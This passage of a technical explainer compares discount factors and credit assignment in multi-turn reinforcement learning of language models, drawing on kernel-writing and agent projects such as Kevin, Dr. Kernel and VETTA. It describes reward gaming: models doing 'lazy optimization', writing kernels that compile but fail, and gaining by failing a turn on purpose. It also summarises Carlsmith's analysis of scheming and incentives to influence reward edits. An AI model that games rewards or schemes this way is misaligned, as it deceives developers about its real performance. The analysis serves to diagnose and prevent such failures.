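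Cutting the episode short is tempting for the same reason, and it also saves time. A developer can see noise in an unstable training curve, but it is harder to notice the strategies that a model never learns because its horizon is short. The alternative is to run more rollouts, which takes more compute. CANOPY's main run used 259,200 rollouts and occupied 64 GPUs for 42 hours.

### Tasks longer than the context window

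For some tasks, training on full-length rollouts is impractical. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours and far exceeds the context window. A judge model grades the resulting code against a detailed rubric. Liu and colleagues avoid training on complete attempts, citing the long running time, late rewards, high variance and unstable credit assignment.

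They first trained the model to imitate long rollouts by a stronger model, cut into overlapping pieces. Each piece starts with the task description and the reading of the paper, followed by as many later turns as fit. Reinforcement learning came next, in stages with time-outs of two, four and six hours. These are the average results on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers:

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
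| General fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Imitation of split rollouts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour time-out | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour time-out | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour time-out | 62.6 |

The score rises with the time-out, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the longer horizon. But the later stages build on the earlier ones, so their scores also reflect more training. A fairer test would be to give a second model the same amount of training with the time-out fixed at two hours.

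Imitation contributed much more than reinforcement learning. It raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733 and the average running time from 1.5 to 8.9 hours. Even the longest time-out in reinforcement learning was shorter than that 8.9-hour average. The model could still learn from cut-off attempts because the rubric gives partial credit for whatever code exists. If only complete success had earned a reward, most two-hour attempts would have scored zero.

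Rollouts in this stage were still too long for the context window, so Liu and colleagues split them again. The judge scores each piece separately, and they subtract the average score of all pieces across all rollouts of the same task. Their notation gives each piece its own version of the code, but they do not specify when the judge grades it. If the judge grades the code at the end of the rollout, the horizon is the full two, four or six hours. If it grades the code as it stood at the end of the piece, the horizon is only that piece, and early work gets no credit for later improvements it makes possible. Early pieces would also tend to score below average because less of the code exists, which adds noise.

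To keep machines busy, Liu and colleagues also pause unfinished rollouts between training updates in the same system and resume them later. This interruption need not shorten the horizon, because the judge can still score the whole attempt afterwards. However, an older version of the model will have written the first part of that attempt.

### The episode that training rewards

A configuration file may define an episode as one conversation or one game, but training can reward effects over a different span. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, Carlsmith calls the natural-looking unit that a developer chose the "intuitive episode". The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. The gradients don't penalise a model for ignoring what happens beyond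 that span.

The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. If training lasts from January 1 to July 1, no gradient can depend on what an action causes after July 1, so the episode is at most six months. It is usually much shorter. A model may still develop goals that extend beyond the episode, but training doesn't directly reward it for doing so.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that makes one choice a day, where the developer calls each day an episode. The agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Giving earns more over many days, but taking adds 1 to the current day's reward, whatever the previous day's agent did. A basic policy gradient method compares actions only by the rewards of the same day, so it trains the agent to take, and the incentivized episode is one day. Carlsmith says his understanding of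 this point is hazy and recommends testing each training method.

Several practices can lengthen the incentivized episode without changing γ. Carlsmith gives the example of going back to edit the rewards of earlier episodes, which means a model could gain from influencing whether anyone edits its reward later. He does not count a rater's prediction of later effects as part of the episode, because those effects haven't happened yet, but he notes that such predictions can also train a model to pursue distant results.

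### An outer loop that rewarded later effects

Adding a second layer of selection can stretch the span too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this on an agent that they trained with γ = 0. The agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on that choice and on its own previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
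|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With γ = 0 the later loss doesn't count, so the agent should learn to defect. Agents that Krueger and colleagues trained with REINFORCE alone almost always did.

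They then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The inner training still used γ = 0, and the outer loop ranked agents only by their reward at the last step of the interval. Even so, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Larger populations made this more common because they contained more unusual agents, and shorter intervals did so because selection happened more often.

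Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations and ran a separate control for each:

- **A longer time scale:** Selection acts on the results of a whole interval, so it can favour agents that benefit from their own earlier cooperation. When the researchers used REINFORCE as the outer loop and had it maximize the total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.
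- **Correlation between successive choices:** An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so cooperation tends to occur in the better row of the table. Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's reward, can mistake this for an effect of the current choice. With γ = 0 and no outer loop, it still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

The second result means that even γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

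Krueger and colleagues also tried a countermeasure, context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment so that the benefit of cooperating goes to another agent. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, though some small populations with short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further, and swapping failed to prevent this.

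These agents had a single parameter and far simpler choices than a language model, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can create such pressure but not how strong it is in practice. Developers of language models also select among training runs, checkpoints and settings. Carlsmith expects that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, and a choice among a dozen runs carries far less information than thousands of updates. The pressure depends on the score used to make the choice. If a developer keeps the model whose users return most often over a month, the selection rewards effects over that month, even if every training episode lasted one response.

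## Setting the discount across turns

In a multi-turn episode, γ_turn sets how much credit an early turn gets for later results. Projects that train language models to write GPU kernels have chosen values from 0.4 to 1 for much the same task. A kernel is a small program that carries out one or more neural network operations on a graphics processor. The model receives a reference version in PyTorch and must write a kernel that gives the same results in less time. A test program compiles, checks and times the kernel and reports the outcome, and the model tries again.

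Each attempt gets its own score, so the discount determines how much training credits an attempt for leading to better ones, relative to its own score.

### What each setting rewards in a first attempt

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, give a kernel that passes the correctness tests this score:

score = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time) / (the kernel's running time)

A kernel that fails scores 0. A correct kernel scores 0.8 if it runs at half PyTorch's speed and 1.5 if it runs 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

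Suppose the model begins one rollout with an ambitious design. The first attempt has a bug and scores 0, the second works but is slow and scores 0.8, and the third is fast and scores 1.5. In another rollout it begins with a simple design that works at half speed, and it never manages to improve it, so it scores 0.8 three times. Baronio and colleagues considered two ways to combine the score rₜ of a turn with the scores that follow:

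Sum: Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Maximum: Rₜ = max(rₜ, γrₜ₊₁, γ²rₜ₊₂, …)

The first turn then has these returns:

| γ_turn | Ambitious, sum | Simple, sum | Ambitious, maximum | Simple, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 0.80 |

At γ = 0, the failed first attempt gets no reward, the same as an attempt that never leads to a working kernel, so training favours whatever works immediately. At γ = 0.4 with the sum, the failed attempt gets 0.32 for the second kernel and 0.24 for the third, so a bug that the model can repair is rewarded more than a hopeless design. At γ = 0.8, the third kernel contributes more than the second (0.96 against 0.64), and the first attempt gets substantial credit for a success two turns later. At γ = 1, only the total score matters, so succeeding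 on the first attempt has no advantage over succeeding on the third if the totals are equal.

The sum ranks the simple design first at every γ in the table because that design scores 0.8 three times, while the ambitious one scores zero on one turn. But the ambitious design ends with a kernel 2.4 times as fast, so a user who needs only one kernel would prefer that rollout. The maximum uses only the best discounted score, so it favours the ambitious design once γ exceeds about 0.73.

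More turns can change the ranking under the sum. If both rollouts continue for a fourth turn and repeat their last score, the ambitious design has the higher sum when γ is about 0.8 or more. At γ = 0.4, its sum stays lower however long the rollouts continue this way. The number of turns and the discount therefore have to be chosen together.

Taking the maximum at γ = 1 gives every turn before the best kernel the same return, whether the turn fixed a serious bug or made the code worse. The sum gives each turn credit for its own score, which makes the useful turns easier to identify.

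### Kevin's low discount

Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 180 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of PyTorch operations. For each task, the model produced 16 rollouts of four turns, and training treated each turn as a separate sample. They first tried two simpler rules for rewarding turns. The first gave each turn only its own score (γ = 0), so it didn't reward weak early kernels for leading to fast ones. The second gave every turn the best score in the rollout, which ignored each turn's contribution and made poor use of the samples.

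They then compared the sum and the maximum, each at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, and tested the resulting models over eight turns. The model trained with the sum and γ = 0.4 made weaker first attempts but improved most over the eight turns. The one trained with the maximum and γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. They chose the sum with γ = 0.4 for the final model, which is also called Kevin.

A discount factor of γ = 0.4 did best in the longest test, even though its effective horizon is only 1.7 turns and a score three turns later keeps only 6% of its weight. A model can improve a kernel over eight turns without planning that far ahead. It only needs to make the current kernel better each turn, and it can repeat this skill beyond the four turns of training.

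Baronio and colleagues' method of normalising returns may also have favoured a low γ. They compared all 64 attempts at a task with one another, regardless of turn. If every attempt scored 0.8, the return for a first turn would be 1.30 at γ = 0.4 and 3.20 at γ = 1, while the return for a last turn would be 0.80 in both cases. First attempts then look better than last ones merely because more turns follow. This bonus for position adds noise to the updates, and a low γ keeps it small.

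The discount affects how the model's summaries are rewarded, as well as its code. A response could run to 16,384 tokens, later 22,000, so Baronio and colleagues had the model write a short summary after each kernel and deleted the full reasoning. At γ = 0, a clear summary would earn no reward, because it can only improve later turns.

The Kevin paper compares Kevin with a model trained on single attempts. Both models had 128 attempts at each of 100 new tasks, divided in three ways. The speedup for each task is that of the fastest correct kernel relative to PyTorch, or 0 if no kernel was correct.

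| Attempts per task | Speedup, Kevin | Speedup, single-turn training | Tasks solved, Kevin | Tasks solved, single-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 rollouts of 1 turn | 0.65 | 0.70 | 76% | 73% |
| 32 rollouts of 4 turns | 1.02 | 0.81 | 83% | 79% |
| 16 rollouts of 8 turns | 1.10 | 0.85 | 82% | 82% |

With eight turns, Kevin and the model trained for single attempts both solved 82% of the tasks, but Kevin's best kernels were considerably faster. Multi-turn training thus seems to have mainly helped Kevin improve kernels that already worked. The difference in speed was smaller for a typical rollout than for the best of 16, with an average speedup of 0.40 for Kevin and 0.35 for the other model. With one turn, Kevin's kernels were slightly slower than the other model's.

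This comparison does not isolate the effect of the discount, because Kevin was trained to read test results and revise its code, while the other model was never shown any feedback during training. A model trained over four turns with γ = 0 would have had the same practice as Kevin, but each turn would have been credited only with its own reward. Baronio and colleagues tried this setting early on but do not report a comparable score for it.

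### No discount over three turns

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the sum with γ = 1 when training Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton, a language that hides some hardware details. A correct kernel scored 1 plus its speedup, which they capped at 3, and a failed kernel scored 0. Each rollout had up to three turns. They compared each attempt only with attempts at the same task from the same turn, which removed most of the position noise described above.

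They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with γ = 0, which substantially lowered the share of first attempts that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain that first attempts shape later ones, so crediting them for later turns encourages better early kernels.

That explanation is incomplete. At γ = 0, training rewards a first attempt for exactly the thing they measured, its own score. Adding later scores should, if anything, distract from it. Two other effects may account for the result:

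- **More informative failures:** If all 16 first attempts at a task fail, they all score 0, and with γ = 0 they produce no update. With γ = 1, the later scores show which failures were close to working.
- **Larger updates for first turns:** At γ = 1 the first turn's return adds up three scores and the last turn's return contains only one. The first turn's returns therefore usually vary more and take up a larger share of each update.

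Kevin's training gives some support to the first explanation. Baronio and colleagues saw the reward level off in single-turn training and noticed that many failed kernels needed only a small fix. These kernels scored 0, so training discouraged them along with the hopeless attempts. Kevin's variant with the sum and γ = 0.4 also made weaker first attempts, even though a low γ puts more emphasis on a turn's own score. A developer who cares only about first attempts may therefore benefit from a γ above 0.

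The two projects got different results on whether multi-turn training as a whole improves first attempts. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that it did, compared with single-turn training. When each rollout had one turn, Kevin solved slightly more tasks than the single-turn model, but its kernels were slower.

An undiscounted sum can also discourage risk. In this scoring scheme, a correct kernel that only matches PyTorch earns 2, so three of them earn 6. Two failures followed by a kernel with the highest possible score earn only 4. If the return were the maximum score across turns instead of the sum, the riskier sequence would do better, with 4 against 2.

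Liu, Xu and colleagues found that their model often took the safe option of rewriting a trivial part of the computation and leaving the rest to PyTorch, which they call lazy optimization. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the total running time on the GPU. They blamed a reward that did not distinguish trivial improvements from meaningful ones. They added a reward for the share of running time that the model's own kernels cover, and filtered out most samples where this share was low. Together, these changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. The summed return may also have contributed, but they did not test the maximum in its place.

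### A discount counted from the first turn

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Triton kernels for AMD's processors. They used γ = 0.6 over three turns, which looks like a compromise between the other two projects. But their discount works differently, because they calculate one return for the whole rollout:

G = r₁ + 0.6r₂ + 0.36r₃

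All three turns share this return, which is 1.02 for scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.5. Kevin's formula at γ = 0.6 would also give the first turn 1.02, but it would give the third turn 1.5, its own score in full. Here that score is multiplied by only 0.36, and the other two terms only add noise to the third turn's update.

This is the turn-level version of the factor γ^(t−1) that most token-level implementations leave out. With this factor, a lower γ gives the first turn less credit for later scores and also weakens the training of later turns. Liu, Huang and colleagues wanted this emphasis on early turns and note that the first turn gets 51% of the total weight. Using the same γ = 0.6 in Kevin's formula would train repairs much more strongly.

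The effect of the discount also depends on the scores for partial success. In this project, a kernel earns 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct results and up to 1.5 for speed. With γ = 0.6, a rollout of three kernels that compile but give wrong results has a return of 0.4 × 1.96, or 0.78. If the first two kernels don't compile and the third is correct but no faster than the reference, the return is 0.36 × 1.4, or 0.50. The first rollout gets the higher return even though it never produces a working kernel. At γ = 1, the second rollout gets the higher return, 1.4 compared with 1.2.

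Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding compilation but dropped that reward because the model began to write kernels that compiled and did not work. Liu, Huang and colleagues kept a compilation reward because so few early attempts succeeded that rewarding correctness alone gave almost no signal.

In the ablation, training on single turns instead of several lowered the share of correct kernels on a 184-task benchmark from 33.2% to 20.1%. The test allowed three iterations with feedback, which suits a model trained to revise its work. The ablation did not vary γ, so it supports training over several turns but not the choice of γ = 0.6.

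### Rewarding the first turn directly

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, do not use a discount per turn. They work for Moore Threads, which makes GPUs, and want a model that gets a kernel right on the first attempt, since every further attempt costs time for compiling and testing. They warn that rewarding only the best turn or the last one would encourage weak first attempts that rely on later repairs. Their reward for a rollout is

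R = 0.75 × (first score) + 0.25 × (best score) + (bonus for early success)

The bonus is larger for success on the first turn than on the second, and zero after that. Only the first response receives updates. The later turns, at most two, only test whether the first attempt was repairable.

Most failures score −1, and a correct kernel scores at least 1. A first attempt that fails and can't be repaired therefore gets −1. A failed first attempt that the model repairs on the second turn gets about −0.5 plus the smaller bonus, and one that works immediately gets at least 1 plus the larger bonus. For scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.5, the formula without the bonus gives 0.375, which equals the discounted sum at γ = 0.3. This match holds only for these scores, but it shows how strongly the formula favours the first turn.

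When rollouts end as soon as a kernel passes the tests, the model can't learn from later turns how to speed up a correct kernel. Kevin's rollouts continue after a success, and most of its advantage over single-turn training appeared in those additional turns.

When Cheng and colleagues trained their 27-billion-parameter model without this reward scheme, the average share of correct kernels fell from 88.6% to 83.5%. The test used single attempts, so the scheme seems to have served its purpose. But they removed the whole scheme at once, so the result does not show whether 0.75 is a good weight or how much the bonus contributed. Removing either of two other parts of the training method, which deal with hard tasks and outdated samples, lowered the share by at least as much.

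### How much the four projects can settle

The last row but one applies each project's formula to the same three scores.

| | Kevin | Dr. Kernel | AMDKernelVault | MusaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in training | 4 | Up to 3 | 3 | Up to 3 |
| How scores combine | Sum from each turn on | Sum from each turn on | One sum for the rollout | First score and best score |
| γ_turn | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | None |
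| First turn's return for 0, 0.8, 1.5 | 0.56 | 2.30 | 1.02 | 0.375, without bonus |
| Alternatives tested | γ = 0.8, the maximum | γ = 0 | No other γ | Training without the scheme |

All four projects improved considerably on the models they started from, so no single value of γ is essential for a task of three or four turns. We can't rank the values from these results, because the projects used different models, programming languages, scoring rules, tests and ways of normalising returns. Even within Kevin's comparison, the best γ seemed to depend on whether training used the sum or the maximum.

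The direct comparisons cover few values of γ, apparently with one training run each. Nobody compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 1 in the same setup. Baronio and colleagues stopped after 80 gradient steps because of limited computing power, which they say also kept them from running more thorough ablations, such as varying the number of turns. A higher γ gives noisier returns and might need longer training before it improves results.

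Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained one model with the group's average as the baseline and another with RLOO's baseline. For 16 valid rollouts, the scores differ only by a factor of 15/16, but the first run levelled off after about 200 steps and the second did better at every turn. Later turns can have fewer valid rollouts, which makes the factor smaller and less uniform, but part of the gap may be chance. If so, chance could also explain part of the gap in a single comparison between two values of γ.

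### Discounting a single final outcome

Kernel tasks are unusual because each attempt gets a score. A research agent, by contrast, may search and read for dozens of turns before receiving one reward for its answer. With only that final reward, lowering γ just reduces the credit that early turns receive.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent of this kind, which takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. If a rollout has T steps and its answer is correct, step i receives

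r · γ^(T−i)

where r is the outcome reward. The last step gets the full reward and earlier steps get less. The purpose is to encourage shorter searches, by the same pressure to finish sooner that a discount creates within a single response.

Moonshot AI does not give the value of γ, which strongly affects how much credit early steps receive in a long rollout. In a rollout of 23 steps, the first step keeps 80% of the reward at γ = 0.99 and 32% at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.4, which works for Kevin's four scored attempts, it would keep only about two billionths.

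Even a moderate discount can make the agent stop too soon. Suppose a search of 5 steps finds the right answer 40% of the time, and one of 23 steps finds it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 or 0, the first step has these average returns:

| γ_turn | 5 steps, 40% correct | 23 steps, 70% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

When the discount factor is below about 0.97, the shorter search has the higher discounted return. Favoring shorter searches could hurt performance. In an early experiment, Moonshot AI let its model discard documents it no longer needed so that it could continue for longer. The model trained this way used 30% more iterations and performed better because it gathered more information.

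The decay applies only to correct rollouts, so if a wrong answer has a negative score, the agent can't reduce the penalty by failing later.

Moonshot AI reports that reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%. It gives no comparison with γ = 1, so this result doesn't show whether the decay shortened searches or affected accuracy.

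### Signs of a wrong setting

Weak first attempts can have opposite causes. If γ is too low, a first attempt gets no credit for being a good starting point. If the reward depends only on the best turn, with little or no discount, a failed first attempt is not penalized as long as a later one succeeds. An average over all turns hides the difference between these cases, so a developer should record the scores for each turn separately, as Cheng and colleagues do for the first turn and the best one.

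If final results keep improving while first attempts stagnate or get worse, the model is probably relying on repairs, and more weight on the first turn should help, as in MusaCoder. If both stagnate and many groups contain only failed first attempts, the first attempts may be missing credit from later turns, and a higher γ is worth trying. In either case, comparing the model with one trained on single turns shows how good first attempts could be.

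When the model's actions determine how long a rollout lasts, training risks encouraging needless extra turns. Suppose a rollout ends with the first correct kernel and uses AMDKernelVault's scores, 0.4 for a kernel that only compiles and 1.4 for a correct one that is no faster. Solving the task immediately earns 1.4. Writing a kernel that compiles but fails, then a correct one, earns 0.4 + 1.4γ, which is more than 1.4 when γ exceeds about 0.71. Training would then reward the model for failing once on purpose. A rising number of turns without better final kernels would be a warning sign.

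Developers can remove this incentive in several ways. Kevin's training used a fixed number of turns, so the model could not gain by prolonging a rollout. Developers could also lower γ, stop rewarding partial success, or add a bonus for finishing early. MusaCoder's average number of turns fell during training with such a bonus, but the bonus may not be the cause, since any model needs fewer repairs as it improves.

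Premature stopping is harder to notice because shorter rollouts look like greater efficiency. If most tasks are easy, average accuracy may even rise while the model stops too early on the few that need a long search. A developer can test for this by making the trained model continue for several turns after it would normally stop. If its accuracy on hard tasks clearly rises, the model is stopping too soon. A training run with γ closer to 1 would then show whether the discount is the cause.

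## Using separate discounts for turns and tokens

The kernel and research agents described above counted delay in turns, so it made no difference how much the model wrote in each one. PPO for agents usually works differently. According to *Turn-PPO*, most implementations treat every token of the whole episode as a step, as they would for a single response. With γ_token below 1, the horizon in turns then depends on how verbose the model is. If a reward arrives at the end of turn k+n, its weight at the last token of turn k is

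γ_token^(Lₖ₊₁ + … + Lₖ₊ₙ)

where each L is the number of tokens the model writes in that turn.

The horizon in turns can therefore shrink during training, even with the same configuration, because the model learns to reason at greater length. It can also differ between models on the same task. In the *Turn-PPO* experiments, Qwen3 wrote much longer reasoning than Qwen2.5 on the same simulated shopping task. An early decision can also lose credit because later turns are long, even if the decision had nothing to do with their length.

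Setting γ_token = 1 removes both this dependence and the discount between turns. If λ is below 1 and the critic is poor, credit still fades with every token. *Turn-PPO* recommends fixing both γ and λ at 1 in token-level PPO because even a tiny reduction makes early tokens "effectively invisible" and causes training to diverge. The alternative is to measure delay in turns when passing credit from one response to another, and to handle the tokens inside each response separately.

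### A critic that counts turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into two nested ones. The steps of the outer problem are complete responses, called utterances, and the steps of the inner problem are the tokens within one utterance. Each inner episode ends when its utterance does.

The outer problem has a critic with its own discount. Suppose the model produces utterance a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) then moves towards

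r + γ_turn V(s′)

where V(s′) is the average of Q over the utterances that the current policy might produce in s′. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the utterance. The inner problem uses this advantage as its only reward, and REINFORCE applies it equally to every token. An optional token-level baseline reduces noise, and its training targets have no discount. A reward three turns away therefore gets the factor γ_turn³ whether those turns contain 30 tokens or 3,000.

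Zhou and colleagues used different discounts for different tasks:

| Task | Longest episode, in turns | γ_turn | Effective horizon, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective text game | 60 | 0.98 | 50 |
| Guessing a word or city in twenty questions | 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Online shopping | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |

In each case 1/(1−γ_turn) is close to the number of turns in the episode, so a reward on the last turn keeps about a third of its weight when discounted back to the first turn. This is a reasonable starting point for a developer who wants some discounting but still wants rewards at the end of the task to influence early turns. A developer can't use this rule to set a token-level discount without knowing the length of the turns in advance.

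The paper also gives a theoretical reason to prefer a turn-level critic. Zhou and colleagues compare a turn-level critic that uses γ with a token-level critic that uses γ^(1/L), where every utterance is padded to L tokens. The two critics have the same horizon and differ only in step size. The upper bound on the error in the advantage estimates is γ√L times as large for the token-level critic, or 7.6 times for γ = 0.95 and L = 64. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual errors may differ by much less.

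The experiments are less controlled. With a small GPT-2 model playing Twenty Questions, ArCHer reached an average return of −17 after fewer than 1,000 samples, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. Much of the gap is probably because ArCHer reuses old conversations to train its critic and PPO discards them, but the discount may also have contributed. The paper lists γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.95 for PPO. If these apply per token, as they normally would in token-level PPO, PPO's effective horizon was 20 tokens, or about three short questions, while ArCHer's was 20 questions.

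### Passing credit between turns and then within them

ArCHer gives all tokens in an utterance the same credit unless it uses the optional baseline. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep separate credit for each token while training agents that see their surroundings as images, in tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and navigation. They argue that ordinary GAE is unstable here because it works backwards one token at a time, so a reward at the end of the episode has to pass back through many tokens.

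Bi-level GAE makes two passes. The first treats each turn as one step and runs GAE with γ_turn and λ_turn to compute an advantage Aₖ for each turn k. The second places Aₖ on the last token of turn k and runs GAE backwards through that turn's tokens with γ_token and λ_token. It stops at the turn's first token, so token-level discounting never crosses from one turn to another.

*Turn-PPO* omits the second pass. The critic makes one prediction per turn, after the latest message from the environment, and every token in the response gets the same advantage Aₖ. PPO's clipping also applies to the whole response, so it can exclude the entire turn from the update if the response's probability has changed too much.

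In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the same turn-level advantages for a model that controls simulated household robots, but clip each token separately. They argue that a value for an individual token means little in such tasks, because the environment responds only to complete actions.

### Where the credit lands

In turn 1 of the earlier customer file example, the model asks what counts as a duplicate, which takes 20 tokens. In turn 2 it writes code, either a one-line command of 20 tokens or a script of 400 tokens. The code works in both cases and earns a reward of 1, the only reward in the episode.

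To isolate the effect of the discount, suppose the critic predicts zero everywhere and λ is 1 at both levels. Token-level GAE uses γ_token = 0.99 and skips the user's words, as the token-level version in *VAGEN* does. Bi-level GAE uses γ_turn = 0.9 between turns and γ_token = 0.99 within them. Turn-level GAE uses only γ_turn = 0.9.

| Token | Plain, short code | Plain, long code | Bi-level, short code | Bi-level, long code | Turn-level, either |
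|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the question | 0.68 | 0.015 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Last token of the question | 0.82 | 0.018 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First token of the code | 0.83 | 0.018 | 0.83 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Last token of the code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With plain GAE, the question loses almost all its credit when the code gets longer, even though the question was just as useful. Bi-level GAE gives the question the same credit whether the code is short or long, because the reward passes from turn 2 to turn 1 in a single step.

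Bi-level GAE still discounts early tokens heavily within a long response. The first token of the 400-token script gets 0.018, about a fortieth of what the first token of the earlier question gets. Separate discounts remove the effect of verbosity between turns, but long responses still require γ_token to be 1 or extremely close to it. The same applies to λ_token when the critic is poor.

With γ_token = 1, bi-level and turn-level GAE give identical results in this example. They differ when the critic's predictions change in the middle of a response. If the prediction rises after the model chooses the right column to compare, bi-level GAE can give that choice more credit than the comments at the end of the script, while turn-level GAE gives both the same credit. Whether assigning credit within a response helps depends on how accurate the critic's predictions are for unfinished text.

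### Varying credit around the level of the turn

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a critic with two outputs, one that predicts the return before each response and another that does so before each token. They run GAE twice over the whole episode, once with turns as steps and once with tokens as steps, and then combine the results. For token j of turn k, the credit is

Aₖ,ⱼ = Aₖ(turn) + α [Aₖ,ⱼ(token) − average of A(token) over the response]

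The term in brackets averages zero over the response, so the average credit of the response's tokens equals the turn's advantage. The factor α sets how far individual tokens can depart from that average. Chen, Yang and colleagues set both γ and λ to 0.95 for turns and 1 for tokens on all four benchmarks.

Suppose the final turn has four tokens, and the critic predicts 0.5 before each of the first two and 0.9 before each of the last two. The response succeeds and earns 1. The turn's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The token advantages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 after subtracting their average. At α = 1 the four tokens get 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The last two get less because success was already likely when the model wrote them.

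At α = 3 the credits are 1.1, 1.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so training slightly discourages the last two tokens even though the response succeeded. The first token gets as much credit as the second, although only the second changed the prediction. Chen, Yang and colleagues caution that these differences do not measure what would happen if one token were replaced.

The method's horizon is also longer than γ_turn = 0.95 suggests. With γ_token = λ_token = 1, all the tokens in a response share the same observed return, so subtracting the average cancels it. What remains is

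α (V̄ − Vⱼ)

where Vⱼ is the critic's prediction before token j and V̄ is the average prediction over the response. Vⱼ depends only on earlier text, so it works like any other baseline and has no effect on the average update. V̄ does have an effect, because token j influences all the predictions that come after it. In a response of L tokens, that is L − j of the L predictions. If the critic is accurate and L is fixed, the average credit of token j is therefore

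(effect on the discounted return) + α (L − j)/L × (effect on the undiscounted return)

The second part has no discount because the token-level estimates run through the entire episode at γ_token = 1. This part vanishes near the end of a response, so a reward ten turns later counts for 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of an immediate one. At the start of a long response with α = 3, the same reward counts for (0.60 + 3)/(1 + 3), or 90%. The model is therefore trained with a much longer horizon on the first words of a response, where it often decides what to do, than on the last ones.

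Subtracting the average still seems to matter in practice. On WebShop, the simulated store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 72.8% of purchases correctly with the formula above and 55.0% when α multiplied the raw token advantages instead. The gap is probably due to noise, because the raw token advantages contain the observed return of up to 15 turns, multiplied by 3, while the centred ones contain only the critic's predictions.

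The best α varied between tasks. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced it on the household tasks of ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. Chen, Yang and colleagues used an α of 3 for WebShop, 1 for ALFWorld and 0.25 for ScienceWorld. A developer who adopts this method therefore has another parameter to tune for each task, and that parameter also affects the horizon, by the derivation above.

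### What the experiments compare

Three of the papers compare token-level and turn-level advantages directly. Success rates are percentages, while the figures from *Turn-PPO* are average rewards.

| Paper | Task | Token-level | Both levels | Turn-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ERA* | Household planning, unseen task types | 48 | Slightly above token-level | 60 |
| *ERA* | Robot arm, unseen task types | 35.4 | Slightly above token-level | 43.8 |
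| *Turn-PPO* | WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | Not tested | 0.75 |
| *Turn-PPO* | WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.77 | Not tested | 0.80 |
| *Turn-PPO* | WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | 0.54 | Not tested | 0.55 |
| *Turn-PPO* | Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle), Qwen2.5-3B | 1.93 | Not tested | 2.29 |
| *Turn-PPO* | Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.90 | Not tested | 3.74 |
| *VETTA* | Sokoban, reward only for success | 35.4 | 84.9 | 78.1 |
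| *VETTA* | Sokoban, rewards along the way | 29.2 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| *VETTA* | ScienceWorld | 40.6 | 52.2 | 50.7 |

In the *ERA* rows, "both levels" means bi-level GAE, and in the *VETTA* rows it means the method with α. Turn-level advantages beat token-level ones in every row, by a little on WebShop and by a lot on Sokoban. None of these rows isolates the effect of the discount, because the comparisons change the level at which advantages are computed, and usually the horizon too.

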